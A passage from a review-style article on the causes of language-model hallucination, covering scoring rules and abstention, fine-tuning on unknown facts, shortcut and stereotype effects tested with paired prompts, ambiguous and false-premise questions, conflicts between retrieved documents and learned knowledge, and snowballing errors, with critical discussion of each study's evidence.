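On questions about 500 people, places and other subjects, 73.0 percent of the first model's claims were supported, compared with 80.1 percent of the second's. The models made almost the same number of supported claims (7,882 and 7,842), so the second was not more accurate simply because it wrote less. Some unsupported claims may still have been true, and the rewriting could have changed the answers in other ways. The comparison suggests that removing false claims helps, but it does not show how many a training set can contain before errors increase.

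### Reinforcement learning and abstention

Kalai and colleagues showed that common scoring rules reward guessing, but they did not train models under different rules. Kang and colleagues had already done this on a small scale, using reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B on questions it could either answer or decline. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Declining also lost 3 points in one version of the training and scored 0 in the other.

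If an answer is correct with probability q, its expected reward is 5q − 3. If abstaining loses 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, the model never gains by abstaining. If abstaining loses nothing, the model should answer only when q is above 0.6. Consistent with this, as questions became less familiar, the model that lost points for abstaining guessed more and the other abstained more. Only the reward for abstaining differed between the two models, so this is direct evidence that scoring during training can cause guessing.

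The reward model, which scores responses in RLHF, may also lack the relevant knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones. Such a reward model could therefore reward a chatbot for inventing details about obscure subjects.

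Further training can also increase abstention. The developers of OLMo 3 released versions of their 7-billion-parameter model from successive stages of training, and Becker and colleagues asked each version for the same 500 biographies. The model refused 9 times after supervised fine-tuning and 200 times after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. After reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, it refused 229 times, and the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported had risen from 30.7 to 51.8 percent. Each stage used different data as well as a different method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

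### Small models and invented facts

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable systems are thought to have. Fine-tuning on new facts can increase errors in several model families, in both short answers and biographies. The effect probably occurs in larger models too, but its size is much less certain.

Gekhman and colleagues saw the largest losses when they kept training long after accuracy had peaked, a practice developers try to avoid. The losses were smaller when Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses. Accuracy on a set of factual questions was 82.0 percent before fine-tuning and 79.5 percent afterwards, although it had been higher partway through. When they added a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those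 of an earlier version, accuracy on the same questions rose to 85.2 percent. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta took the precaution of matching the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining.

Invented facts let researchers control exactly what a model has seen, but the choice of names can change the result. An experiment that used only random identifiers would not have shown the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues found with realistic names. Gekhman and colleagues used real facts because they were concerned that a model might treat invented ones differently.

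Commercial models go through several more stages of training after supervised fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues did not test whether the benefit of removing unknown claims lasts through those stages, and the large changes between versions of OLMo 3 suggest that later training could outweigh it.

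## Paired prompts that reveal shortcuts and social bias

Researchers can also look for causes without retraining a model, by changing one detail of a prompt and comparing the answers. The weights stay the same, so any consistent difference must come from the changed detail. In some pairs the answer changes even though the detail should make no difference, and in others the answer stays the same when the detail should change it.

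"George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that George Bush is a politician from Texas. "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply this, even though the conclusion is still true. A model that says the conclusion follows in both cases has not based its answer on the statement. It may have relied on how familiar the conclusion is, which often works because familiar claims tend to be true. This is called shortcut learning, which means relying on a surface pattern that usually predicts the right answer but does not make it right.

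### Familiar conclusions and common words

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, used pairs like this to test LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one so that the conclusion should no longer follow, though when they checked by hand, it still did in 9.6 percent of cases. They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to answer that a conclusion followed from a random premise when it had answered that the conclusion was true as when it had not. The ratios for GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 2.2 and 2.0.

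These are faithfulness errors, because the premise does not support the conclusion. Alansari and Luqman argue that hallucination is less frequent in inference tasks, where a model picks from a few fixed options. A model limited to fixed options can't invent details, but it can still accept a conclusion that the premise doesn't support.

The wording of the task may have contributed. It asked, "Given [premise], is it true that [conclusion]?", and a model could have answered whether the conclusion was true regardless of the premise. But instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference. Fine-tuning is not necessary for the effect, since LLaMA and PaLM showed it after pretraining alone.

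McKenna and colleagues also replaced names in the prompts, which should not affect the answer. "India exports tons of rice" implies that India exports rice, and the same inference works for any place and any food. With the original names, GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3 percent of valid inferences. This fell to 75.7 percent with placeholders such as "location X", 66.5 percent with rare names and 55.3 percent with common ones. All three models did worse with common names than with rare ones, so models seem to find it harder to reason about an unfamiliar claim when it involves a place that appears often in their training data.

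Word frequency is another shortcut. Specific terms tend to be rarer than general ones, and inferences often go from the specific to the general, as in "anyone who sprints also runs". A model could therefore do fairly well by accepting a conclusion whenever its wording is more common than the premise's. To test this, McKenna and colleagues counted phrases in Google's collection of digitised books and replaced the names in the prompts with placeholders so that the models could not recognise the facts. With random premises, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a conclusion when its wording was more common than the premise's.

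Familiarity mattered more than word frequency. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on questions where relying on familiarity gave the right answer and 10.8 where it gave the wrong one. The same comparison for word frequency gave scores of 53.5 and 43.2. The size of the effect also depended on the questions. On another inference test, PaLM's score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4 when familiarity was misleading.

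### Wrong answers from models that know the facts

These models are now old, but newer ones make related mistakes. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on two sets of questions, with web search turned off.

The first set uses pairs of scientists with very similar careers, picked from 9,090 Wikipedia profiles. Gemini wrote a description that fitted both people in a pair, then added a fact that ruled one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model being tested has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the correct answer is Witten.

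The researchers asked in separate conversations whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had. If a model answers both correctly but still chooses Einstein, the error is hard to attribute to missing knowledge. The table gives results for all 2,925 questions. "Low" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model could do before answering.

| Model | Wrong choices, names only | Wrong choices, profiles supplied | Wrong choices when both fact checks were right | Share of names-only errors with both fact checks right |
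|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 0% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
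| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

Gemini's error rate may be low partly because it helped write the questions. The prompt also required every model to choose one of the two names, so none could abstain.

The fact checks probably overstate some models' knowledge, because they were yes-or-no questions. A model that has learned one fact and guesses the other has an even chance of getting both right. Claude at the low setting got exactly one check right on 667 questions, so several hundred of the 2,233 questions on which it got both right could involve a lucky guess. Lucky guesses are less likely to explain Gemini's results. At the low setting, it got exactly one check right on only 84 questions, yet it chose the wrong scientist on 57 questions after getting both checks right.

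Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a theory in which common associations in the training text compete with the association that the prompt calls for. Under their assumptions,

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ πₛ / π꜀,

where πₛ and π꜀ are the frequencies of the two associations in the training text. They illustrate this with someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Suppose the association between short distances and walking is 20 times as common as the one between car washes and bringing a car. The theory then predicts that the model will be at least about 20 times as likely to recommend walking.

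This conclusion depends on assuming that the rest of the prompt favours neither association. If the words "car wash" multiplied the odds of driving over walking by 40, the model would favour driving by two to one. An appendix to the paper allows for such evidence and shows that a large enough difference in frequency can still outweigh it. But the researchers did not measure the frequencies or the strength of the evidence, and they acknowledge that they cannot identify frequency as the cause of any particular error.

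Hu and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea, that models prefer the more famous scientist, and found the opposite. GPT-5.2 at the high setting was wrong 8.2 percent of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5 percent of the time otherwise. Errors were also less frequent in the first case in all eight settings. They conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, institution or field, not fame itself.

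A simpler explanation is that models recall facts about famous people more easily, as the document counts from training text would suggest, and so can rule those people out. This also fits the results with supplied profiles. Almost all the errors disappeared when the model could read both profiles, even though any association between Einstein and the Nobel Prize was still in its weights. More reasoning also greatly reduced errors in Claude and DeepSeek. Many of the mistakes may therefore come from failing to recall and compare two facts while answering a longer question, rather than from a strong association with the wrong name.

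The second set contains 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash. Hu and colleagues started with a database of people's word associations and had GPT write scenarios in which the obvious association leads to the wrong choice. In one, an inspector is waiting to test a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk without it. Gemini got 3.6 percent of the questions wrong, GPT 8.8 percent, Claude 16.2 percent and DeepSeek without reasoning 36.4 percent. At least one model was wrong on 211 of the 500.

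Here the prompt contains everything the model needs, so missing facts about particular people cannot explain the errors. But the error rates alone do not show that the tempting association caused them. Testing that would require a matching version of each question without the association, such as one that puts the car wash five kilometres away. If a model recommended driving to that car wash but walking to the nearer one, its answer would clearly depend on distance.

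### Sentence structure and trigger words

The shortcut could also be a sentence's grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model may learn to link a sequence of parts of speech with a topic. In one example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar structure.

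To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using one sentence structure for each kind of fact. Statements about countries, for example, had the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94 percent of sentences correctly when the structure matched the kind of fact, but 40 percent when the structure was one used for another kind. The smaller models showed similar drops.

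The experiment shows that a model can learn to link sentence structure with subject matter, but it is weak evidence about false statements. The researchers deliberately made the sentences vague, so the structure was often the best clue to which fact they wanted. One model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "Spain" when the sentence had the structure used for countries, and with "province" when it had the structure used for saying what kind of thing something is. The test counts "province" as an error because the expected answer was "Spain", but the model had followed the pattern it learned.

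The claim that grammar can override meaning has less support. When the researchers replaced the words with random ones but kept the structure, the largest model's accuracy fell to 13 percent, so structure alone was seldom enough for a correct answer. The model scored 93 percent on sentences meant to have the opposite meaning, but some of these are hard to interpret. In "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with", for example, "lack" and "detachment" largely cancel out.

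Shaib and colleagues also report drops in models they did not train. On one set of questions about the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69 to 36 percent when the prompt used synonyms and an unfamiliar structure. However, they classed a structure as familiar for a given tweet if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. A model is likely to do better on close variants of prompts it has already answered correctly, so the comparison would probably show a drop even without a grammatical shortcut. The researchers call their GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm what data OpenAI had used.

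Individual words can also trigger a false continuation. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt describing a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". The correct answer is Elvis Crespo, but the model OLMo-7B tends to name Elton John, who was not born there. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes the model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film, although the sentence has no bearing on who the singer is.

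They measure the strength of such a link as

Ψ = log [P(output contains o | prompt contains s) / P(output contains o)],

where s is a set of words in the prompt, in order but not necessarily next to each other, and o is a set of words in the output. If Elton John appeared in 2 percent of all outputs but in 20 percent of those that followed a mention of the Lion King, Ψ would be log 10, or about 2.3 using natural logarithms. If the links are independent, their scores add up, and the model gives the false answer when the total for that answer exceeds the total for the true one. The independence assumption is unrealistic for overlapping phrases such as "Lion" and "Lion King", which largely repeat the same information.

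Sun and colleagues look for triggers by generating many new prompts that contain random parts of the original and recording when the false output recurs. This tests a trigger better than a single pair of prompts, because a word that matters in only one sentence will not raise the error rate across the others. They report that the method finds more genuine triggers than standard techniques, and that the links it identifies also appear in OLMo's training text.

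### Social bias as an association

A stereotype can have the same effect as the mention of the Lion King. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a summary placed "Dr. Kim" in South Korea. The surname made that nationality more likely, even though the article did not mention one. *AdvSumm* (2025) tested for this kind of error by replacing one nationality with another and measuring the hallucination rate for each pair. For Asian nationalities, the rates were significantly higher in BART, an older summarisation model, than in a version trained to reduce bias. The debiased version did slightly worse than BART on a few pairs, such as Great Britain and Japan.

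A biased output is not always false. Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, had GPT-2 write stories about people of different nationalities and found that the sentiment of the stories was biased against countries with fewer internet users. A gloomy story can be unfair without making a false claim about the world. Dr. Kim might also really be South Korean, which would make the summary true but still unfaithful.

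Bias in a summary can also come from the article. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) therefore separates bias in the input from bias that the summariser adds, which is the only kind that can make a summary unfaithful.

In *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether stereotypes cause seven models to answer questions about a short passage incorrectly. In one passage, a person with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) calms a neighbour with wavy hair, who is close to breaking a coffee table. The question asks who reacted violently. The correct answer is the neighbour, but a stereotype links PTSD with violence.

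Swapping the two descriptions makes the stereotypical answer correct. In a third version, both neighbours have the same characteristic. The researchers made over 11,000 such passages about age, gender, disability, religion and socioeconomic status. Every model made the most errors when the passage contradicted the stereotype and the fewest when the passage matched it. On the contradicting passages, five of the seven models were wrong more than 12 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini's error rate was below 6 percent on all three versions.

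The swapped pairs are the best evidence, because both passages contain the same two descriptions and differ only in which person each one describes. Contradicting the stereotype significantly increased errors in 32 of 35 combinations of model and bias. The effect was significant in all seven models for disability and socioeconomic status, and in six models each for age, gender and religion.

These results do not show which bias had the largest effect, because the statistic Zhang and colleagues use to measure strength grows with the number of pairs. The statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of pairs in which the model made an error on only one version or only the other. If these numbers are 60 and 40 in 1,000 pairs, the statistic is 4 and the error rates differ by 2 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs and the same error rates, the numbers are 600 and 400 and the difference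 is still 2 points, but the statistic is 40. The passages about age and socioeconomic status were much more numerous than those about gender, so comparing their statistics directly would be misleading.

The type of error the models made supports the idea that stereotypes were responsible. Besides the two neighbours, each question offered two other people as options, at least one of them a bystander in the passage without a relevant characteristic. When the passage contradicted the stereotype, models chose the wrong neighbour more often, but how often they chose one of the other two people did not change significantly. If the altered passages had simply been harder to read, both kinds of error should have increased. The models were also almost as confident in the stereotyped errors as in their correct answers.

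The lower error rate on passages that agreed with a stereotype suggests that some of the correct answers also came from the stereotype. An ordinary accuracy test would count these as successes, and only the swapped passage reveals that the model relied on the stereotype.

### Predicting errors in advance

A shortcut explains an error only if researchers can identify the pattern beforehand and predict which prompts will go wrong and what the wrong answer will be. Otherwise, "shortcut" can become a label for any mistake that looks tempting in hindsight. The stereotype study meets this standard fairly well, because the researchers chose the stereotypes before testing the models and the errors went in the expected direction. McKenna and colleagues' frequency rule does too, because they used counts in books, not the models' answers, to work out which conclusions it favoured.

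The explanation of the scientist questions is much weaker. The prediction based on fame could be measured, and it failed. Hu and colleagues then proposed more specific associations but did not count how often they occur. Researchers could test this proposal on a model with open training text by counting, before they ask each question, how often each candidate's name appears with the relevant award or institution. Errors should be most common where the wrong candidate has the stronger link, even when the model knows both facts equally well. Kang and Choi have counted names that occur together, so this kind of measurement is possible, and the work on knowledge overshadowing predicts error rates from such counts when researchers control the training data.

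Sun and colleagues' framework is harder to test as a general theory of hallucination. It attributes some errors to a false association much stronger than the true one, and others to two associations of similar strength or to the lack of any strong association. It also covers outdated facts, rare facts and random sampling. Almost any error fits one of these descriptions, so a fit is weak evidence for the theory. Its specific claims are easier to check. If The Lion King triggers the answer "Elton John", mentioning the film in new prompts about singers should make that answer more likely, and mentioning an unrelated film should not.

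## Prompts that are ambiguous, false or contradict learned facts

Most prompts in the paired tests had one correct answer. People also ask chatbots questions that have several correct answers or none, and sometimes the prompt itself contains a falsehood. Four situations need separate treatment:

- The question has several readings. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, give the example of someone asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November.
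- The question lacks information that any answer would need. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, imagine a dog owner with a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but does not mention the dog's weight.
- The question has a false premise. A test prompt in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) asks about the Swiss capital, "which I think is Geneva". The capital is Bern.
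- A supplied document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, asked models whom the United States fought in the First World War and supplied a passage in which it declares war on Taiwan.

### Questions with several readings

Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions typed into Google and asked crowd workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had at least two such answers. The most common source of ambiguity was a reference to an event. For example, a question about when two characters in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* marry is ambiguous because they marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Other questions used a name that two people share, or mentioned "the new season" of a programme without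 giving a date.

Many of these ambiguities become clear only after some research. Even the crowd workers missed some readings. When two of them worked on the same question independently, their answers scored 60.8 out of 100 for overlap. Users who ask about an unfamiliar subject are unlikely to do better.

An answer that is correct under one reading of a question is not a factuality error. The premiere date is a true answer to the Harry Potter question, even if the user wanted the date of the general release. But a test that accepts only one answer may mark it wrong. Min and colleagues' questions came from Natural Questions, which Kandpal and colleagues also used in their study of rare facts. They note that annotators' answers to its test questions matched only 49.2 percent of the time, largely because of ambiguity. So some of the errors researchers find with such tests are probably differences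 of interpretation.

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity that is visible in the wording from ambiguity that takes knowledge to notice. A model can respond to "Who won?" with a general request for more detail. But it can only ask whether a user means a film's premiere or its cinema release if it has learned that the film had both, so a model may fail to ask because it lacks that knowledge. The paper also points out that some unambiguous questions have unlimited good answers, so varied answers do not prove that a question is ambiguous.

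Researchers disagree about how a system should respond to an ambiguous question. Min and colleagues want it to list every answer with the interpretation of the question that each one fits, so the user doesn't have to clarify. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposes asking the user instead, and provides a clarification question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions.

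### Missing information and false premises

If a question lacks essential information, a model can give a definite answer only by making something up. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. They created some of these by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems. For example, "Ana has 12 eggs and uses 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?"

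A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or pointed out the problem with the question. A small language model made these judgments and agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Most models recognised questions with no known answer, but they did much worse on questions with missing information or false premises. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, abstained barely more often than the one with 8 billion.

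Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by an average of 24 percent, and it fell even on mathematics, where reasoning training is supposed to help most. Each pair shares its architecture and pretraining, so the drop must come from the further training. Letting one of the reasoning models use more tokens raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but it abstained as often as before or less often, depending on the test. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

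The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training increased abstention on most kinds of question, but supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing information. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced abstention overall. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers encourages models to give definite answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring. But in Becker and colleagues' tests, which asked for biographies, OLMo 3 refused slightly more often after a similar stage. The effect may depend on the type of question and the training data.

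The reasoning models' text before the answer often expressed doubt, but the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when given an instruction that described when to do so. Many of the errors therefore did not come from an inability to detect the problem. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may have different error rates.

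A false premise can also push a model towards a particular wrong answer. Sun and colleagues explain this with their theory of word associations, in which the premise strengthens the link to the false output. For example, a prompt that calls Geneva the Swiss capital would make text about Geneva more likely. AbstentionBench shows that models often accept false premises, but does not test this explanation. A direct test would ask a model for the Swiss capital in a separate conversation, then compare its responses to prompts that mention Geneva, Bern or no city. If the model gave the right answer without the premise but described Geneva when the prompt mentioned it, the premise would have caused the error.

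### Whether to blame the prompt or the model

Anh-Hoang and colleagues try to measure how far hallucinations come from prompts and how far from models. Let H(i, j) be the hallucination rate when model j receives prompt style i. Let H(·, j) be the model's average over n prompt styles, and H(i, ·) the prompt style's average over m models. They define prompt sensitivity (PS) and model variability (MV) as

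PS of model j = (1/n) Σᵢ |H(i, j) − H(·, j)|,

MV of prompt i = (1/m) Σⱼ |H(i, j) − H(i, ·)|.

If a model hallucinates 20 percent of the time with four prompt styles and 45 percent with a fifth, its average is 25 percent and its PS is 0.08. They also define a joint attribution score for the combined effect of prompt and model:

JAS = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ [H(i, j) − H(·, j)] [H(i, j) − H(i, ·)] / (σₚ σₘ),

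where σₚ and σₘ are the standard deviations across prompts and models. They label a model's hallucinations "prompt-dominant" if only PS is high, "model-dominant" if only MV is high, "mixed-origin" if both are high and "unclassified" if both are low. The cutoffs are the medians, 0.079 for PS and 0.057 for MV.

| Model | Average hallucination rate | PS | MV | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
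| LLaMA 2 13B | 31.3% | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed-origin |
| DeepSeek 67B | 23.2% | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 28.4% | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed-origin |
| Gwen | 26.7% | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed-origin |

These scores do not identify causes. DeepSeek has the highest MV but the lowest hallucination rate, and a model can get a high MV simply by being more accurate than the others. If all five models hallucinated 30 percent of the time with every prompt, both scores would be zero and the method would attribute the errors to noise, even if they were systematic. The published labels are also inconsistent with the paper's own rule, since Mistral is below both cutoffs and should be unclassified. The formula gives an MV for each prompt, but the results list one for each model.

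When every model receives every prompt, the separate effects of prompts and models cancel out of the JAS sum. This leaves the average square of the interaction, which is the part of each rate that those effects do not explain. Because a square cannot be negative, JAS is positive whether a combination produces more errors than expected or fewer. A positive score is therefore not enough to support Anh-Hoang and colleagues' interpretation that prompt and model amplify each other's errors.

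Their experiment does show that prompts affect hallucination rates, which averaged 38.3 percent with vague or misleading prompts and 18.1 percent with prompts for step-by-step reasoning. But the comparison does not isolate ambiguity, because the sample step-by-step prompt contains the correct answer, Bern, and the sample vague prompt suggests a wrong one, Geneva. One of the "specific" prompts encourages abstention by telling the model to write "UNKNOWN" if unsure. The paper also gives results for GPT-4 but later states that the researchers did not evaluate it.

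Even a perfect experiment could not always determine what share of hallucinations is due to the prompt and what share to the model. Suppose one model never asks for clarification and hallucinates on 30 percent of vague prompts but on no clear ones. Another model always asks when it needs to and never hallucinates. Making the prompts clear would eliminate all 30 percentage points of error, and so would switching to the second model, because each error requires both a vague prompt and a model that answers without asking for clarification.

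One can still reasonably argue that the prompt is the cause, because adding the dog's weight fixes the problem without any change to the model, and no program can work out the weight from the question. Always asking for clarification would also make a chatbot tiresome to use if more than half of all search questions have several answers.

On the other hand, users often cannot recognize an ambiguity until they know the subject. The reasoning models also gave more unsupported answers than ordinary models to the same questions. A model can state its assumption, list several answers or give the dose as a formula. The case for blaming the model is strongest when it invents a missing fact, such as the dog's weight, because nothing in the prompt supports that fact. The case is weaker when the answer fits one reasonable reading of the prompt, because the answer may be incomplete but not false.

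### Documents that contradict learned facts

When a chatbot searches the web, it may retrieve a document that contradicts what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge), and it has to favour one or the other. In the First World War example, answering "Taiwan" would be a factuality error and answering "Germany" would be a faithfulness error.

Longpre and colleagues created such conflicts by replacing the answer throughout a passage with another name, date or number. They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and measured how often it kept the original answer:

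memorization ratio = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ),

where pₒ is the share of responses that give the original answer and pₛ the share that give the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 29 percent. The 30 other answers do not affect the ratio, although many of them may be wrong.

They fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, on questions paired with passages. It kept the original answer up to 20 percent of the time when trained on Natural Questions, and up to 75 percent when trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. It did this most often on questions that were in the training data or similar to it, and larger versions of T5 did it more often. Adding altered passages to the training data nearly eliminated these errors, so a model can learn to follow the passage.

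Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argue that replacing words in a passage makes it easy to reject. For example, a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA but also mentions the Washington Monument still suggests that the answer is Washington. So they first asked models questions without any documents, then had ChatGPT write coherent passages supporting a different answer. The models could choose their earlier answer, the new answer or "uncertain". The table gives the memorization ratio for questions about people, places and other named subjects.

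| Passages that support the earlier answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

The models almost always gave up their earlier answer when every passage contradicted it. Xie and colleagues also report a "confirmation bias", meaning that models favoured their earlier answer when the passages disagreed with each other. GPT-4 clearly did this, keeping its answer half the time even when two of three passages contradicted it. ChatGPT was less consistent. With one passage on each side, it chose the opposing answer more often than its earlier one, but with two on each side its memorization ratio rose to 63.3 percent. The model had written some of the supporting passages itself, so familiar wording may also have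 influenced its choices.

GPT-4 kept its earlier answer about 80 percent of the time on the most popular subjects. Passage order had little effect on GPT-4 but a large effect on Llama 2 7B, whose ratio was 33.3 percent when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 percent when it came last. Documents can also mislead a model without contradicting it. When the only passage was irrelevant, Llama 2 7B chose an irrelevant answer 92.4 percent of the time, while ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72 percent of the time.

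*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also found that models gave a substitute answer more often when more of the passages contained one. When half the passages contained a substitute, 45.5 percent of answers matched the original and 27.5 percent the substitute. When three-quarters did, 21.9 percent matched the original and 48.8 percent the substitute.

If the document in a test is always wrong, a model could score perfectly by ignoring documents. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) included cases in which the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong. Its 1,294 questions covered subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news.

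| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Kept its own right answer | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |

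All six models followed right documents more often than wrong ones, so they did not simply copy whatever they received. (The paper also gives a figure of 30.4 percent for how often GPT-4o followed a wrong document. This is half the figure in the table, apparently because it counts the same errors as a share of all conflicts, including those in which the document was right.)

Models were less likely to follow a document that contained an implausible answer. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 milligrams, but the reference answer was 30. It switched to the document's figure when that figure was 30 or 45, but stayed with 20 when the document's figure was 3, 12 or 300. The researchers changed only the figure in the document, so the implausible values must have caused the difference.

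The evidence on confidence is less direct, because Wu and colleagues did not change the model's confidence, and questions that produce confident answers may differ in other ways. Across the six subjects, each 10-point increase in the probability of the model's own answer went with a drop of 1 to 4.5 points in how often it followed the document. Choosing between the answers given with and without the document by taking the one with the higher-ranked probability raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent.

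Instructions also affect whether a model follows a document that contradicts what it has learned. The standard prompt in ClashEval told models to use the retrieved text, so a model that repeated a wrong dose was following instructions. A looser prompt that asked for reasonable judgment made GPT-4 less likely to follow the document. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly links models' responses to conflicts to the knowledge a task requires. A model should report a document's claims when summarizing it but question them when fact-checking it. Developers have replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. None of the experiments identifies the parts of the network that resolve a conflict.

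### Continuing from a mistake

A model's own answer becomes part of its input as it writes, so an early mistake can act like a misleading document. In pretraining, the model always predicts the next token from the real text, even if it would have got the previous tokens wrong, which is called teacher forcing. Suppose the training text reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, the capital of Poland". A model may give "Paris" the highest probability after "born in", but its next prediction is still based on "Warsaw". In use, the model might write "Paris" and then have to continue from that mistake, perhaps with "the capital of France".

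Exposure bias is the harm that this mismatch between training and use may cause. But a model could make the same mistake without any mismatch, because people who make a false claim often go on to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) favour this kind of explanation in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, suggesting that models produce further false claims to stay consistent with the first.

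"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether a senator with a certain background had ever existed, and the third whether a series of flights connected two cities. The models usually answered "yes" or "no" in the first token, before working anything out. ChatGPT was right 39.9 percent of the time and GPT-4 16.6 percent. GPT-4 claimed, for example, that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

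Overall, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its false supporting claims in a new conversation, and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. These figures may be too high, because every claim in this check was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well.

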